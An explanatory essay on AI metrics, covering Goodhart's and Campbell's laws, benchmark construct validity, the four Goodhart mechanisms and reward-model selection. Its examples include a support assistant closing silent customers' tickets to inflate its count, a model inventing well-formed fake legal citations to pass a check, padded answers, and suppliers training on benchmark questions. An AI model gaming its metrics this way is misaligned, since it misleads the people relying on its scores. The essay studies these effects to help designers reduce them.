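# Designing metrics for AI systems: perverse effects, ways to reduce them, and trade-offs

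## What a metric is and how it steers an AI system

A metric is a number that people use to judge, reward or steer something, such as a school, a sales team or an AI system. Metrics matter especially in AI because engineers build most modern systems by having a computer repeatedly adjust a model to improve a score. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes this optimisation as central to most current AI approaches. The score usually stands in for something harder to observe, such as whether an answer helped the person who asked, so a system can greatly improve its score without becoming much more helpful.

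### Goal, measure, metric and proxy

If a company hands its customer support to an AI assistant, each complaint might open a ticket in a database, which the assistant can mark as closed. The company's goal is to solve its customers' problems. A goal is what the designer of a metric wants to happen or to know, whether or not anyone can measure it. The database does not record whether a problem was solved, so a customer who gave up looks the same there as one who got a refund.

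The database holds a list of closed tickets. Counting them is a measure, meaning any procedure that assigns a number to some feature of a system. The count becomes a metric when the company uses it to make a decision, such as which of two assistants to keep or how much to pay the supplier. It is also a proxy, because it stands in for a goal that is hard to measure.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, put these distinctions into symbols. S is the set of states a system could be in, and s is one of them, such as one way a week of customer support might turn out. The goal is a function G that gives each state a number, G(s), for how good it really is. The person in charge, whom they call the regulator, knows too little to act on G(s), so they act on a proxy, M(s), and accept only states where M(s) ≥ c, where c is a threshold.

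Suppose 1,000 tickets arrive in a week, and the assistant closes 700 of them and solves the customer's problem in 600. The manager sets c at 850. The supplier then delivers a new version that closes any ticket whose customer has been silent for an hour. It closes 900 tickets and solves the problem in 550. Because M has risen by 200, the new version passes where the old one failed, even though G has fallen by 50.

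Measures can also become metrics without being designed for that purpose. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, gives the example of the Year 1 Phonics Check in British schools. Its developers validated it as a way to identify children at risk of reading difficulties, but it was soon used to grade teachers and schools, which gave staff a stake in the results.

The meaning of "metric" varies between fields. In mathematics, a metric is a rule for the distance between two points. A RAND Corporation report on automated vehicles, which Manheim discusses, uses "measure" for a concept and "metric" for a defined calculation.

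### Three uses in AI

Training is where a metric acts most directly. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose output depends on its parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers that engineers write together as θ. To train a network, they choose a cost function J(θ), also called a loss, which turns the network's errors on a set of examples into a single number. Lower is better. Many cost functions also include a regularisation term, a penalty that discourages the network from fitting its examples too closely. In the commonest method the computer works out how J would change if each parameter moved slightly, and then moves all of them a small step downhill:

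θ_new = θ_old − η∇J(θ_old)

Here ∇J is the list of slopes, one per parameter, and η sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this until J stops falling or the engineers stop the run.

A reward is the same idea with the sign reversed. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. A support assistant might score 1 for each ticket it closes and 0 for each it leaves open. Here the metric shapes the model's own behaviour. Even if the model has no wish to cheat, training reinforces whatever scores well, including behaviour that nobody had in mind when they wrote the grader.

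Even a routine loss involves decisions about what matters. Thomas and Uminsky mention whether to give partial credit, how to weigh false alarms against misses, and how heavily to penalize frequent medium-sized mistakes compared with rare large ones. The last decision can change which version of a system ranks higher. Suppose the assistant tells ten customers how many hours a repair will take. Version A is wrong by 3 hours every time, while version B is exactly right nine times and wrong by 20 hours once. Adding the errors gives 30 for A and 20 for B, so B wins. Squaring them first, as engineers often do, gives 90 for A and 400 for B, so A wins. Both methods are legitimate, and choosing between them means deciding whether one badly misled customer is worse than ten slightly misled ones.

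After training a model, developers measure it again to decide which version to release and what to improve. They often use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems, and report a metric such as accuracy, the share of tasks the system got right. For example, a team with three candidate versions might release the one with the highest score, then spend the next month working on the tasks where it lost points. Testing doesn't change the model's parameters as training does, but the metric's influence builds up across versions as developers make these decisions. Developers also have options that a training procedure lacks, such as choosing which benchmark results to publish.

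A metric can also trigger a decision by an institution, such as a company's management, a regulator or a court. Thomas and Uminsky cite teachers who lost their jobs because of an algorithm, although others had described them as "creative and motivating". They also describe how the American bank Wells Fargo used cross-selling (selling further products to existing customers) to measure long-term customer relationships. Under intense pressure to raise the figure, and in an unethical sales culture, employees opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts.

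Manheim discusses the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies that needs a quantifiable trigger. The trigger would apply to a company making enormous profits from being the first to invent general AI. Nobody can check it in advance, since the event it is meant to influence might happen only once.

In these cases the institution responds to the number, and the people or firms under its authority then respond to the institution. One metric can serve all three uses. For example, a company might use the same ticket count to train the assistant, rank it against a rival and set its supplier's fee.

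### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

The observation that a measure changes once people steer by it is older than modern AI. Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, wrote about evaluating social reforms in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). His law, which Manheim and Garrabrant quote, is that the more heavily people rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the figure, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" that it was meant to track.

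Government targets for emergency department waiting times in English hospitals in the 2000s seem to have caused both harms. Thomas and Uminsky report that officially 90% of patients were seen in under four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they were. Some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to move extra staff into the emergency room, or kept patients queuing in ambulances. Patients' faulty memories might explain some of the gap between the two percentages, so the cancelled operations are stronger evidence of harm.

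Goodhart's law came out of monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy, as a manageable step towards controlling inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of the money supply, or monetary aggregate, that had shown the most stable relationship with national income in cash terms, and hence with inflation. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down.

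Charles Goodhart, a British economist, looks back on the episode in *Goodhart's law* (2018). He grants that the oil shock and the property bust of 1973–74 would have weakened some relationships anyway, but he was struck that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the aggregates that governments had targeted. This comparison is the best part of the evidence, because the shocks hit the whole economy while governments targeted only some aggregates.

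He stated the law in a paper at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. It holds that a regularity seen in statistics "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it in order to control something. A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia identifies the paper as the first to mention the law. He meant the law as a humorous, throwaway line, and says it rested on limited empirical observation and no deeper analysis.

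The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, an anthropologist's comment on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was writing about examination results, and adapted the line from Hoskin (1996), who gave the law in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".

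Campbell describes how people under pressure corrupt the number and how the work suffers too. Goodhart describes how a statistical regularity collapses, so that an observer can no longer use it to infer one thing from another. Manheim draws much the same contrast. Goodhart's wording applies directly to a model in training because the regularity can collapse without anyone cheating, while Campbell's fits developers and institutions better.

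Goodhart later brought the two closer by pointing out that authorities who set a target want to be seen to meet it, and may ignore manipulation they notice by the people they regulate.

The slogan omits Goodhart's words "tend to". Thomas and Uminsky observe that deep learning (the training of large neural networks) by definition makes a measure the target. Many trained networks work, which would be impossible if every measure became worthless once it was a target. A more careful term is the Goodhart effect, the weakening or reversal of the link between a metric and its goal when someone optimises the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant sort these effects into four kinds by cause. How far the link weakens depends partly on optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training or selection favours a high score.

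### The two design problems

Manheim says a designer has to solve two problems. The first is to specify a metric that corresponds to the goal and that someone can evaluate, which he considers well recognised but still often ignored. The second is to limit the metric's perverse effects, meaning the harms to the goal that using the metric causes. These include gaming, which is raising a metric by means that do not serve the goal. He calls the second problem critical and thinks fewer people recognise it.

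Manheim's negative example for the first is the h-index, which the physicist J. E. Hirsch proposed for rating scientists. A researcher has an index of h if h of their papers have at least h citations each. Hirsch recommended it as easy to compute from an existing citation database, and Manheim argues that Hirsch chose it largely because the data were available. Manheim also finds the stated goal, "scientific output", too poorly specified for any metric to capture, even if no scientist games the index.

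The second problem can appear even when the measure was reasonable at first. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and who announces that part of the grade will depend on the number of questions asked. The students then ask more questions, including ones that get in the way of learning. The teacher's observation was correct, but it described students who asked only because they wanted to know.

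The problems have to be addressed separately. The support company could address the first by asking customers, a week later, whether their issue had gone away, which would be a better measure than its ticket count. But if the supplier's fee then depends on the answers, the supplier has a motive to survey only customers who seemed pleased.

### What designers want from a metric

Manheim defines seven desiderata, or desirable properties, for a metric, mostly through questions a designer should ask. Validity and reliability belong on the list too, and the RAND report on automated vehicles calls for both. The table defines all nine and applies each to the ticket count.

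| Property | Definition | The ticket count |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | How much it takes to collect the data and compute the number | Nearly free |
| Availability | Whether the necessary data already exist, and with what delay they arrive | Already in the database |
| Immediacy | Whether feedback comes fast enough to guide behaviour | Same day |
| Simplicity | Whether people understand the inputs and what the metric encourages | Anyone can follow it |
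| Fairness | Whether rewards match the actual goal, without favouring some groups or pushing costs onto others | Penalises an assistant that gets the hard cases |
| Trust | Whether administrators and participants can rely on each other not to manipulate the metric | Poor if the supplier runs the database |
| Non-corruptibility | How well the metric resists cheating and altered data, by participants or administrators | Weak, since the assistant closes its own tickets |
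| Validity | The degree to which a score supports the claim that someone makes from it | Weak, since closed does not mean solved |
| Reliability | The degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result | High, since two counts of one log agree |

The ticket count does well on everything a manager would notice in the first week. It is unfair to whoever gets the hard cases and weak on trust, non-corruptibility and validity, but the last three weaknesses may stay hidden until somebody asks the customers. This partly explains why organisations adopt such metrics so readily. Designers cannot demand all nine properties, because several of them conflict. Manheim advises spending effort on a metric in proportion to its importance and the likelihood of manipulation. Where both are low, he accepts an easy metric, as long as somebody chose it deliberately rather than taking the first number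 to hand.

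## Whether a metric measures what it is meant to

Suppose a language model correctly answers 90% of the questions on a mathematics benchmark. Its developer can report that figure without further argument. But if the developer says the model is good at mathematical reasoning, somebody has to show that the questions measure mathematical reasoning. That ability is a construct, an abstract quality that nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports a claim about a construct. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of qualities such as personality, which they could not check against anything visible.

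### From a construct to a claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a chain of steps. The benchmark's creators choose a phenomenon, or construct, design a task that should reveal it, apply a scoring rule to the answers, and use the scores to make a claim about the phenomenon.

Their worked example is GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems from 2021. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short answers to problems such as how many eggs a farmer has left after starting with 30 and selling two boxes of six. The scoring rule is exact match, which gives credit only if the model's answer is the same as the stored one, here 18. The claim is that a model with a higher score reasons better.

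To answer a GSM8K question, a model has to read it correctly and do the arithmetic as well as plan the steps, so a model that plans the right steps but makes a subtraction error gets the question wrong. GSM8K's creators noticed this and gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would rather change the benchmark, so that a model can answer with an expression such as 30 − 2 × 6 and the scoring program calculates the result.

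A model's training data may also have included the test questions, a problem known as contamination. When other researchers tested models on new questions similar to GSM8K's, scores dropped significantly, which suggests that some of the original performance came from memorization.

The last link depends on how broad the claim is, so the same score can be good evidence for a narrow claim but weak evidence for a broad one. For example, Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but are more doubtful when people use it to make claims about logical reasoning in general.

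### Four kinds of validity

Content validity is the degree to which a task covers all the important parts of the construct it is meant to measure. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Because AIME bans calculators, its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A benchmark built only from these questions leaves out arithmetic with large numbers, which Bean and colleagues describe as a weakness of language models.

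Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts later performance that people care about. User ratings can lack it. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2020) with two AI systems that helped people make decisions. Participants rated one system as more helpful and trusted it more, but performed significantly better with the other, and their ratings did not predict their performance.

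Convergent validity means that measures of the same construct agree. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical skill, a model that does well on one should do well on the other. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by construct, and compared their rankings of the models. Benchmarks for the same safety construct often agreed only weakly. Some of them may be invalid, or their creators may mean different things by the construct's name.

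Discriminant validity means that measures of different constructs agree less than measures of the same one. If a mathematics score correlates as strongly with a geography score as with another mathematics score, it may reflect only how good the model is at benchmarks. Desai and colleagues often found this pattern among capability benchmarks, such as those for reasoning and knowledge.

Their clearest single case is the accuracy score on BBQ, a question-answering benchmark for social bias. Its ranking of models was closer to the rankings from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. Burnell and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2023 with a different method, so the result is less likely to be an accident of one dataset. In recent commercial releases, developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result. A developer could raise the score by making a model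 better at reasoning, and readers would think the model had become less biased.

### How a reliable score can be invalid

A benchmark can give the same result every time and still be wrong about the construct. One way to see how is to split a score into three parts:

score = construct + systematic error + random error

Random error varies between runs, so averaging over many runs reduces it, but systematic error stays the same. Suppose a model has memorised many of a benchmark's answers and scores 92, 91 and 92 on three runs, but scores 70 on new questions of equal difficulty. The three benchmark scores are highly reliable, but they overstate the model's ability by about 22 points. Another hundred runs would make the average benchmark score more precise without reducing this error.

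An unreliable score also limits validity, since a number that changes at random cannot track anything closely. Reliability is much easier to check than validity, because a developer can rerun the test, whereas finding systematic error takes new questions or other evidence about what the test is meant to measure.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues studied how well creators of language-model benchmarks deal with these problems. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and natural language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening of titles and abstracts by a language model, GPT-4o mini, left 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

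One reviewer coded each article, and a second independently coded a random sample of 46 to check consistency. The table shows some of the main results alongside how often the two reviewers agreed.

| Finding | Share of articles | Reviewer agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Defines the phenomenon | 78.2% | 53.7% |
| Definition is contested, among articles that give one | 47.8% | 48.8% |
| Offers evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% | 53.7% |
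| Compares results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% | 61.0% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | Not reported |

Across all 30 questions, reviewers agreed 68.1% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so Bean and colleagues also report a corrected figure, the Brennan–Prediger kappa:

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

P is the observed agreement and k is the number of possible answers. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than random guessing, and 1 means perfect agreement. The average κ was 0.524, reported as moderate. But on the yes-or-no question of whether an article defines its phenomenon, κ was 0.073, barely above chance.

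This makes several of the headline percentages rough. The figure for contested definitions is also in doubt because the appendix counts 225 contested and 203 widely agreed phenomena, which would put the contested share at about 53%. It seems safe to say that about half of the definitions are contested and about half of the articles defend their benchmark's validity, but a difference of a few percentage points means little.

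The reviewers also found that fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and that 12.3% took their questions only from data that were easy to get. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it represents academic practice better than the whole field. The few articles with statistical tests have mostly dealt with random error, and a confidence interval around a contaminated score does not correct for the contamination.

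### Estimating a capability from many benchmarks

If every benchmark is flawed, combining many of them might still reveal the capability behind the scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by one of the review's co-authors, tries to do this with statistics. The usual starting point is a latent factor model, which psychologists use to infer abilities from test results:

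x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of a model's scores on p tests, and f is a shorter list of k hidden capabilities, called factors. L is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each capability is linked to each test, and e is the list of errors specific to each test. For example, a score on questions about dates might be 0.7 times an ability to parse instructions, plus 0.2 times common sense, plus an error. A computer picks the loadings that best explain which scores rise and fall together. High loadings on the tests that should measure a capability then indicate convergent validity, and lower loadings on the rest indicate discriminant validity.

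Language models add a complication, because larger ones tend to do better at almost everything. Kearns argues that a factor model can therefore mistake size for a general ability. His alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes each model's size explicitly:

B′ = L[w log n] + E

B′ holds all the models' scores, n their parameter counts, w the effect of size on each capability, and E the errors. He first transforms the scores so that their relationship with size can follow an S-shaped curve, which starts at the level of random guessing and flattens near a perfect score.

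Kearns fitted an ordinary factor model and his own version to public results for 4,395 AI models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles. The ordinary version produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the subtasks share, and larger AI models scored higher on it. His version produced three substantial factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first was most strongly related to simple counting and parsing, the second to tasks such as detecting sarcasm and judging causes, and the third to tracking a situation through many steps.

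Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion created by size. His results only partly support this, because a version he fitted with transformed scores but no size variable split the factors almost identically (41%, 37% and 14%). The S-shaped curve, rather than the size variable, seems to have broken up the general factor. Adding size did improve two standard measures of fit that penalise complexity.

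He also tested prediction by hiding one subtask at a time, estimating capabilities from the other 18, and using the weakest 80% of models on the hidden subtask to predict the scores of the strongest 20%. His statistical model's average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an earlier method that compresses the scores without allowing for test-specific errors, and 3.561 for a prediction from size alone. His model beat the earlier method on 12 of 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and a single subtask produced about 70% of it.

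The thesis shows how a researcher can calculate convergent and discriminant validity. It does not establish that the three factors are real capabilities of the models, and Kearns says that his data cannot support causal claims. Pooling cancels only errors that differ between tests, and more data will not change that. All 19 subtasks are multiple choice, so skill at that format would look like a capability. This is a practical worry, because Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same format sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks for the same construct.

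### Whether good prediction is enough

In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that correlations can't settle what a test measures. For a test to be valid, they say, the attribute it is meant to measure must exist, and differences in that attribute must cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets both conditions, because heat makes the liquid inside expand. On this view, a reasoning benchmark is valid only if models have something that deserves to be called reasoning and having more of it causes higher scores.

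The opposing view is that stable prediction is enough. If a benchmark has correctly predicted which of the last twenty models would solve more customer problems, a company can use it to choose the twenty-first without a theory of what is inside the model.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, does not go that far, but he rejects the causal account for language models. He thinks it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning rather than behave in ways that resemble it. Researchers who study the inner workings of models have found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge, but have not convincingly found one for reasoning. A defender of the causal account could reply that nobody should then claim to measure reasoning in models. Freiesleben considers this too restrictive,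 because people find terms like "reasoning" useful for describing and predicting what models do.

He prefers an older idea from the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who defined a construct by its place in a network of expected relationships. Researchers would expect reasoning, for example, to show up in tasks such as continuing a sequence or solving a syllogism, and to correlate with working memory. They write down these expectations first, then check whether the scores fit them. This is a stricter test than prediction, because a metric can predict one outcome well and still have the wrong relationships with everything else.

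A quantity can predict scores on a task without measuring the skill the task tests. In Kearns's data, a model's parameter count predicts scores on some subtasks moderately well, explaining up to 52% of the variation. But it doesn't measure the skills those subtasks test, because adding parameters to an untrained network would not make it better at anything.

Predictions also weaken when they pass through an intermediate step. Manheim gives the example of a sports team that uses 100-metre times as a metric for athleticism, which in turn relates to success in the sport. Suppose each of the two links has a correlation of 0.6. The correlation between sprint times and success could then lie anywhere in this range:

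0.6 × 0.6 ± √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.6²)) = 0.36 ± 0.64

That runs from −0.28 to 1. Two respectable correlations are compatible with a metric that points slightly the wrong way.

It is enough for a score to predict the goal when the score is used only for forecasting, the new cases resemble the old ones, and nobody changes their behaviour because of the score. The last condition usually fails when a metric is used to steer a system. It then matters what causes the score to rise, because that determines whether raising it will also achieve the goal. Designers need evidence that improving the thing people care about raises the score and that few other things do, but they don't need to prove that reasoning exists inside a model.

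### Health costs as a proxy for health needs

American health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used one. It gave each patient a risk score, and the health system treated a high score as a sign of need, but the algorithm predicted how much the patient's care would cost.

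Cost depends on access to care as well as on illness. Black patients had less access, so the health system spent less on them than on White patients with the same level of need. Cost is still a natural choice of proxy because sick people need more treatment, treatment costs money, and insurers already have the bills.

Suppose two patients are equally ill. One sees doctors regularly, and their care costs $9,000 a year. The other struggles to get appointments, and their care costs $5,000. If an algorithm offers extra help to patients whose predicted cost is above $7,000, only the first patient gets it. Improving the algorithm's accuracy couldn't fix this, because a perfect prediction of cost would produce the same result.

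Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients with the same risk score and found that the Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The score therefore did not measure need equally well for both groups. Removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The case is a problem for both sides of the argument about causes. A predicted cost could be accurate and still be a bad guide to who needs help. But illness does cause costs, so the proxy also meets a loose reading of Borsboom and colleagues' second condition. The proxy failed because access to care also affected costs, and access differed between the groups. A designer therefore has to ask whether the thing they want to measure affects the score, and what else affects it.

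The same score could be valid for an insurer planning next year's budget, but it was not a valid measure of need. This happened without anyone gaming the algorithm, because the proxy was wrong from the start. A proxy can also lose validity later, when people or training procedures optimise it.

### Vague and conflicting goals

In the health case, most people would agree that the goal was to help those who needed it most, but often there is no such agreement. Manheim describes a committee whose members have different goals and may not realise it. If the goals conflict, there may be no metric that correlates positively with all of them.

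Suppose the company with the customer-support assistant has two managers. One wants the assistant to refuse every refund that the policy doesn't cover, and the other wants it to pay whenever that would keep a customer. In disputed cases, the assistant can't please both. A better survey or a larger sample can't help, because the managers disagree about what counts as success.

With three people, the group's preferences can even go in a circle. Suppose they rank three versions of the assistant:

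| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager 1 | A | B | C |
| Manager 2 | B | C | A |
| Manager 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three people compare A, B and C. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No metric can reproduce these majorities, because if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, A must score higher than C.

Manheim's larger example is education. People want it to prepare students for jobs, make their lives satisfying, encourage curiosity and produce informed citizens. The people who set priorities seldom discuss these aims, which are hard to measure and often conflict. Schools and colleges use grade averages and completion rates instead, and these correlate poorly with the long-term outcomes. Some of those outcomes also arrive too late to measure.

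Benchmarks for alignment (how well a system follows people's intentions and values) often target contested qualities such as harmlessness. Two people can agree on what a model's answer says and still disagree about whether it is harmful. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark creators to state which definition they use, say what it excludes (for example, that memorised answers don't count as reasoning), and measure its components separately. Readers then know what the score means, but they may still not accept the definition.

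Manheim recommends structured discussion to uncover the differences, followed by a compromise on a goal that everyone finds acceptable, even if nobody thinks it ideal. He argues that a metric built on incompatible goals is often worse than doing nothing. His argument is convincing when rewards would depend on the metric, because people would then work hard towards something nobody had chosen. Until the group settles on a goal, it can measure progress towards each member's goal separately, but it has no valid metric for overall success.

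### When the measure replaces the goal

Even when the goal is clear and the proxy is reasonable, people can gradually forget that the two differ. Choi, Hecht and Tayler named this "surrogation" in *Lost in Translation* (2012), a study of how managers respond to performance measures. For instance, a manager whose task is to make customers happier may come to believe that the satisfaction score is the same thing as customer satisfaction.

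Surrogation differs from gaming in that the person sincerely believes a higher score means success, whereas an employee who games a customer survey knows that the customers are no happier. In Choi, Hecht and Tayler's experiments, managers chose options that raised the measure even when these worked against the strategy behind it. Paying them according to a single measure made this worse, but the tendency remained when the researchers removed the payment, and even when raising the measure cost the managers money, so greed cannot be the whole explanation.

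Later work by Black, Meservy, Tayler and Williams found that merely showing managers a measure can lead them to confuse it with the goal it represents. This matters for AI teams, who see benchmark scores constantly. Kearns observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. A team that thinks this way has no reason to check whether a score is valid, because it no longer distinguishes the score from what it is meant to measure.

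In a follow-up study, Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that managers surrogated less if they had helped select the strategy the measure represented. Taking part in the discussion without helping to choose the strategy did not seem to have the same effect.

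## Why optimising a metric pulls it away from the goal

Even a valid metric can stop tracking its goal once someone optimises it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. These often occur together, but telling them apart helps a designer because each calls for a different remedy.

### Regressional effects

Every imperfect score depends partly on luck, so picking the highest scores also selects for luck. Suppose a developer has a language model write 1,000 answers to the same question and keeps the one a grader scores highest. That answer is probably good, but the grader has probably also overrated it.

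For normal distributions (bell curves), a short calculation gives the size of this effect. Let M = G + e, where M is the score, G the true quality and e the grader's error. Assume that G and e are normal, independent of each other and centred on zero, and write var for variance, the usual measure of spread. Then:

expected G given M = kM, where k = var(G) / (var(G) + var(e))

To prove this, take the part of the quality that kM fails to predict, R = G − kM. Then work out its covariance with M, which measures how far the two rise and fall together:

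cov(R, M) = cov(G, M) − k var(M) = var(G) − k(var(G) + var(e)) = 0

The covariance of G and M is var(G), because e does not vary with G. R and M are both sums of the same two normal variables, so zero covariance makes them independent. R therefore averages zero at every score, and the expected quality is kM.

With equal variances, k is 1/2. A score of 4 then predicts a quality of 2, and the other 2 points are expected error.

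If both variances are 1, the best of 10 answers has an expected score of about 2.2 and an expected quality of 1.1, while the best of 1,000 has an expected score of 4.6 and an expected quality of 2.3. Both the quality and the overestimate roughly double. When no other mechanism is at work, the highest-scoring answer is still the best choice, and the only mistake is to treat its score as an accurate measure of its quality.

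Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric. A more accurate grader reduces it. For example, cutting the error variance to a quarter raises k from 0.5 to 0.8. To estimate how good the winner really is, a developer can multiply its score by k, or test it again with a second grader whose errors are independent of the first grader's.

### Extremal effects

People learn how a metric relates to a goal from ordinary cases, but optimising the metric produces unusual ones. An extremal effect occurs when the relationship no longer holds in those unusual cases.

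Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions. In one, the designer's model was too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. In the other, the relationship itself changes in the new region. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds faster than it was built for.

One example in AI is the reward model, a neural network trained on human ratings to predict how people would rate an answer. Developers often use one to grade a language model's answers during training. The raters saw ordinary answers, but training gradually produces answers unlike any they rated, and the reward model's predictions for these are little more than guesses.

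Unlike a regressional effect, an extremal effect can make the goal fall while the score rises. It may also come without warning, because the metric works well until the system moves away from the cases where it was checked. The remedies are to keep the system close to those cases, stop optimising early, or collect new ratings for the new kinds of answer.

### Causal effects

A metric can correlate with a goal even if raising the metric does not itself raise the goal. Suppose answers with citations tend to be more accurate because careful writers check their facts and cite their sources. If a developer rewards citations, a model can learn to add them without checking any facts.

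Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of case metric manipulation, since it changes only the metric. Their example is a teacher who alters students' grades. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning models, uses a check that would be easy to manipulate. It counts the citations whose volume, year and page numbers are plausible for a known series of American law reports. A model rewarded for passing this check could invent well-formed citations to cases that don't exist, and the paper recommends the check only as a fast filter before a database search.

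Someone can also weaken the relationship between a metric and a goal by acting on a cause they share. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine two tests whose scores correlate partly because some students are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, scores may rise on both tests, but one score then predicts the other less well. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi distinguish three causal structures, including this one, and conclude that a model trained without regard to causal structure can end up misaligned with the true goal.

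A causal effect can occur even when people understand how things work. A planner may know exactly where the wind blows, but building many windmills there changes the wind. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives recommendation systems as the standard AI case, because their suggestions change what users do, which changes the data developers use to train and test them.

The remedy is to test how changing the metric directly affects the goal. The developer could add citations to a random half of the answers and check whether readers of those answers end up better informed. The developer could also select among existing answers instead of training the model to produce more citations, since selection alone leaves the causes unchanged.

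### Adversarial effects

In an adversarial effect, another party with different goals exploits the metric. Suppose a company chooses its AI supplier by a public benchmark. A supplier that knows this can train its model on the benchmark's questions, and the company then favours suppliers that are willing to do so.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two cases. In the first, parties know which metric the regulator will use and pursue their own aims. In the second, the regulator pays parties according to the metric. They call the second case a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

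Possible remedies include keeping the test secret, auditing the results, and weakening the incentive to cheat. None works permanently, because the other party can adapt.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to Garrabrant's earlier version of the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful and that the regressional effect doesn't seem to be what Goodhart had in mind. Both objections are reasonable. An adversary works through the other three mechanisms, for instance by searching for answers that the grader badly overrates, so "adversarial" describes who breaks the link between metric and goal rather than how. The regressional effect alone never makes a higher score a worse choice. Designers still need both categories because a measure that copes with honest error may fail against a determined opponent, and even mild selection inflates scores.

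### Answer length as a hard case

Human raters often prefer longer answers, so a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher. If training then produces long, poor answers, any of the four mechanisms could be responsible.

Length may be a noisy sign of quality, so some of the longest answers are heavily padded (regressional). Extra length may improve answers up to 500 words, the range that raters saw, but make them worse beyond it (extremal). Informative answers may be long because they contain more facts, so adding words without adding facts does not improve an answer (causal). Or a supplier may know that raters prefer long answers and tell its model to pad them (adversarial).

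A developer could tell some of these patterns apart with an experiment. They would first collect answers that the model wrote without any reward for length, and have experts judge them. If the naturally long answers are better, but by less than expected from their scores, the pattern is regressional. If quality rises with length and then falls, it is extremal. They would then ask the model to lengthen a random half of its short answers. If naturally long answers are good but the lengthened ones are no better than before, the quality probably comes from something else that long answers have in common.

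The best fix depends on the type of effect. A length limit would help with an extremal effect, but if the effect is causal, a model could still pad every answer up to the limit, so the developer would do better to reward the facts themselves.

### Why rare large errors matter most

The regression formula is reassuring because it assumes normally distributed errors, which are almost never huge. With other error distributions, selecting strongly on the metric can be useless, even if the metric looks just as accurate overall.

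Suppose a developer has 10,000 answers, with 1,000 at each level of true quality from 1 to 10. Grader A scores every answer either one point too high or one point too low, with equal probability. Grader B is right except on ten answers, one at each quality level, that trigger a bug and receive between 20 and 50 extra points. The two graders look almost equally accurate, because the correlation between score and quality is about 0.94 for A and 0.93 for B.

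The ten answers that A scores highest all have a quality of 10. The table shows what happens when the developer selects with B.

| Answers selected by grader B | Share that triggered the bug | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 0.1% | 5.5 |
| Top 1,000 | 1% | 9.96 |
| Top 100 | 10% | 9.55 |
| Top 20 | 50% | 7.75 |
| Top 10 | 100% | 5.5 |

Moderate selection with B works very well, but the ten answers that B scores highest are no better than a random sample. Only an enormous error can produce such a high score, so strong selection picks answers whose scores contain these errors.

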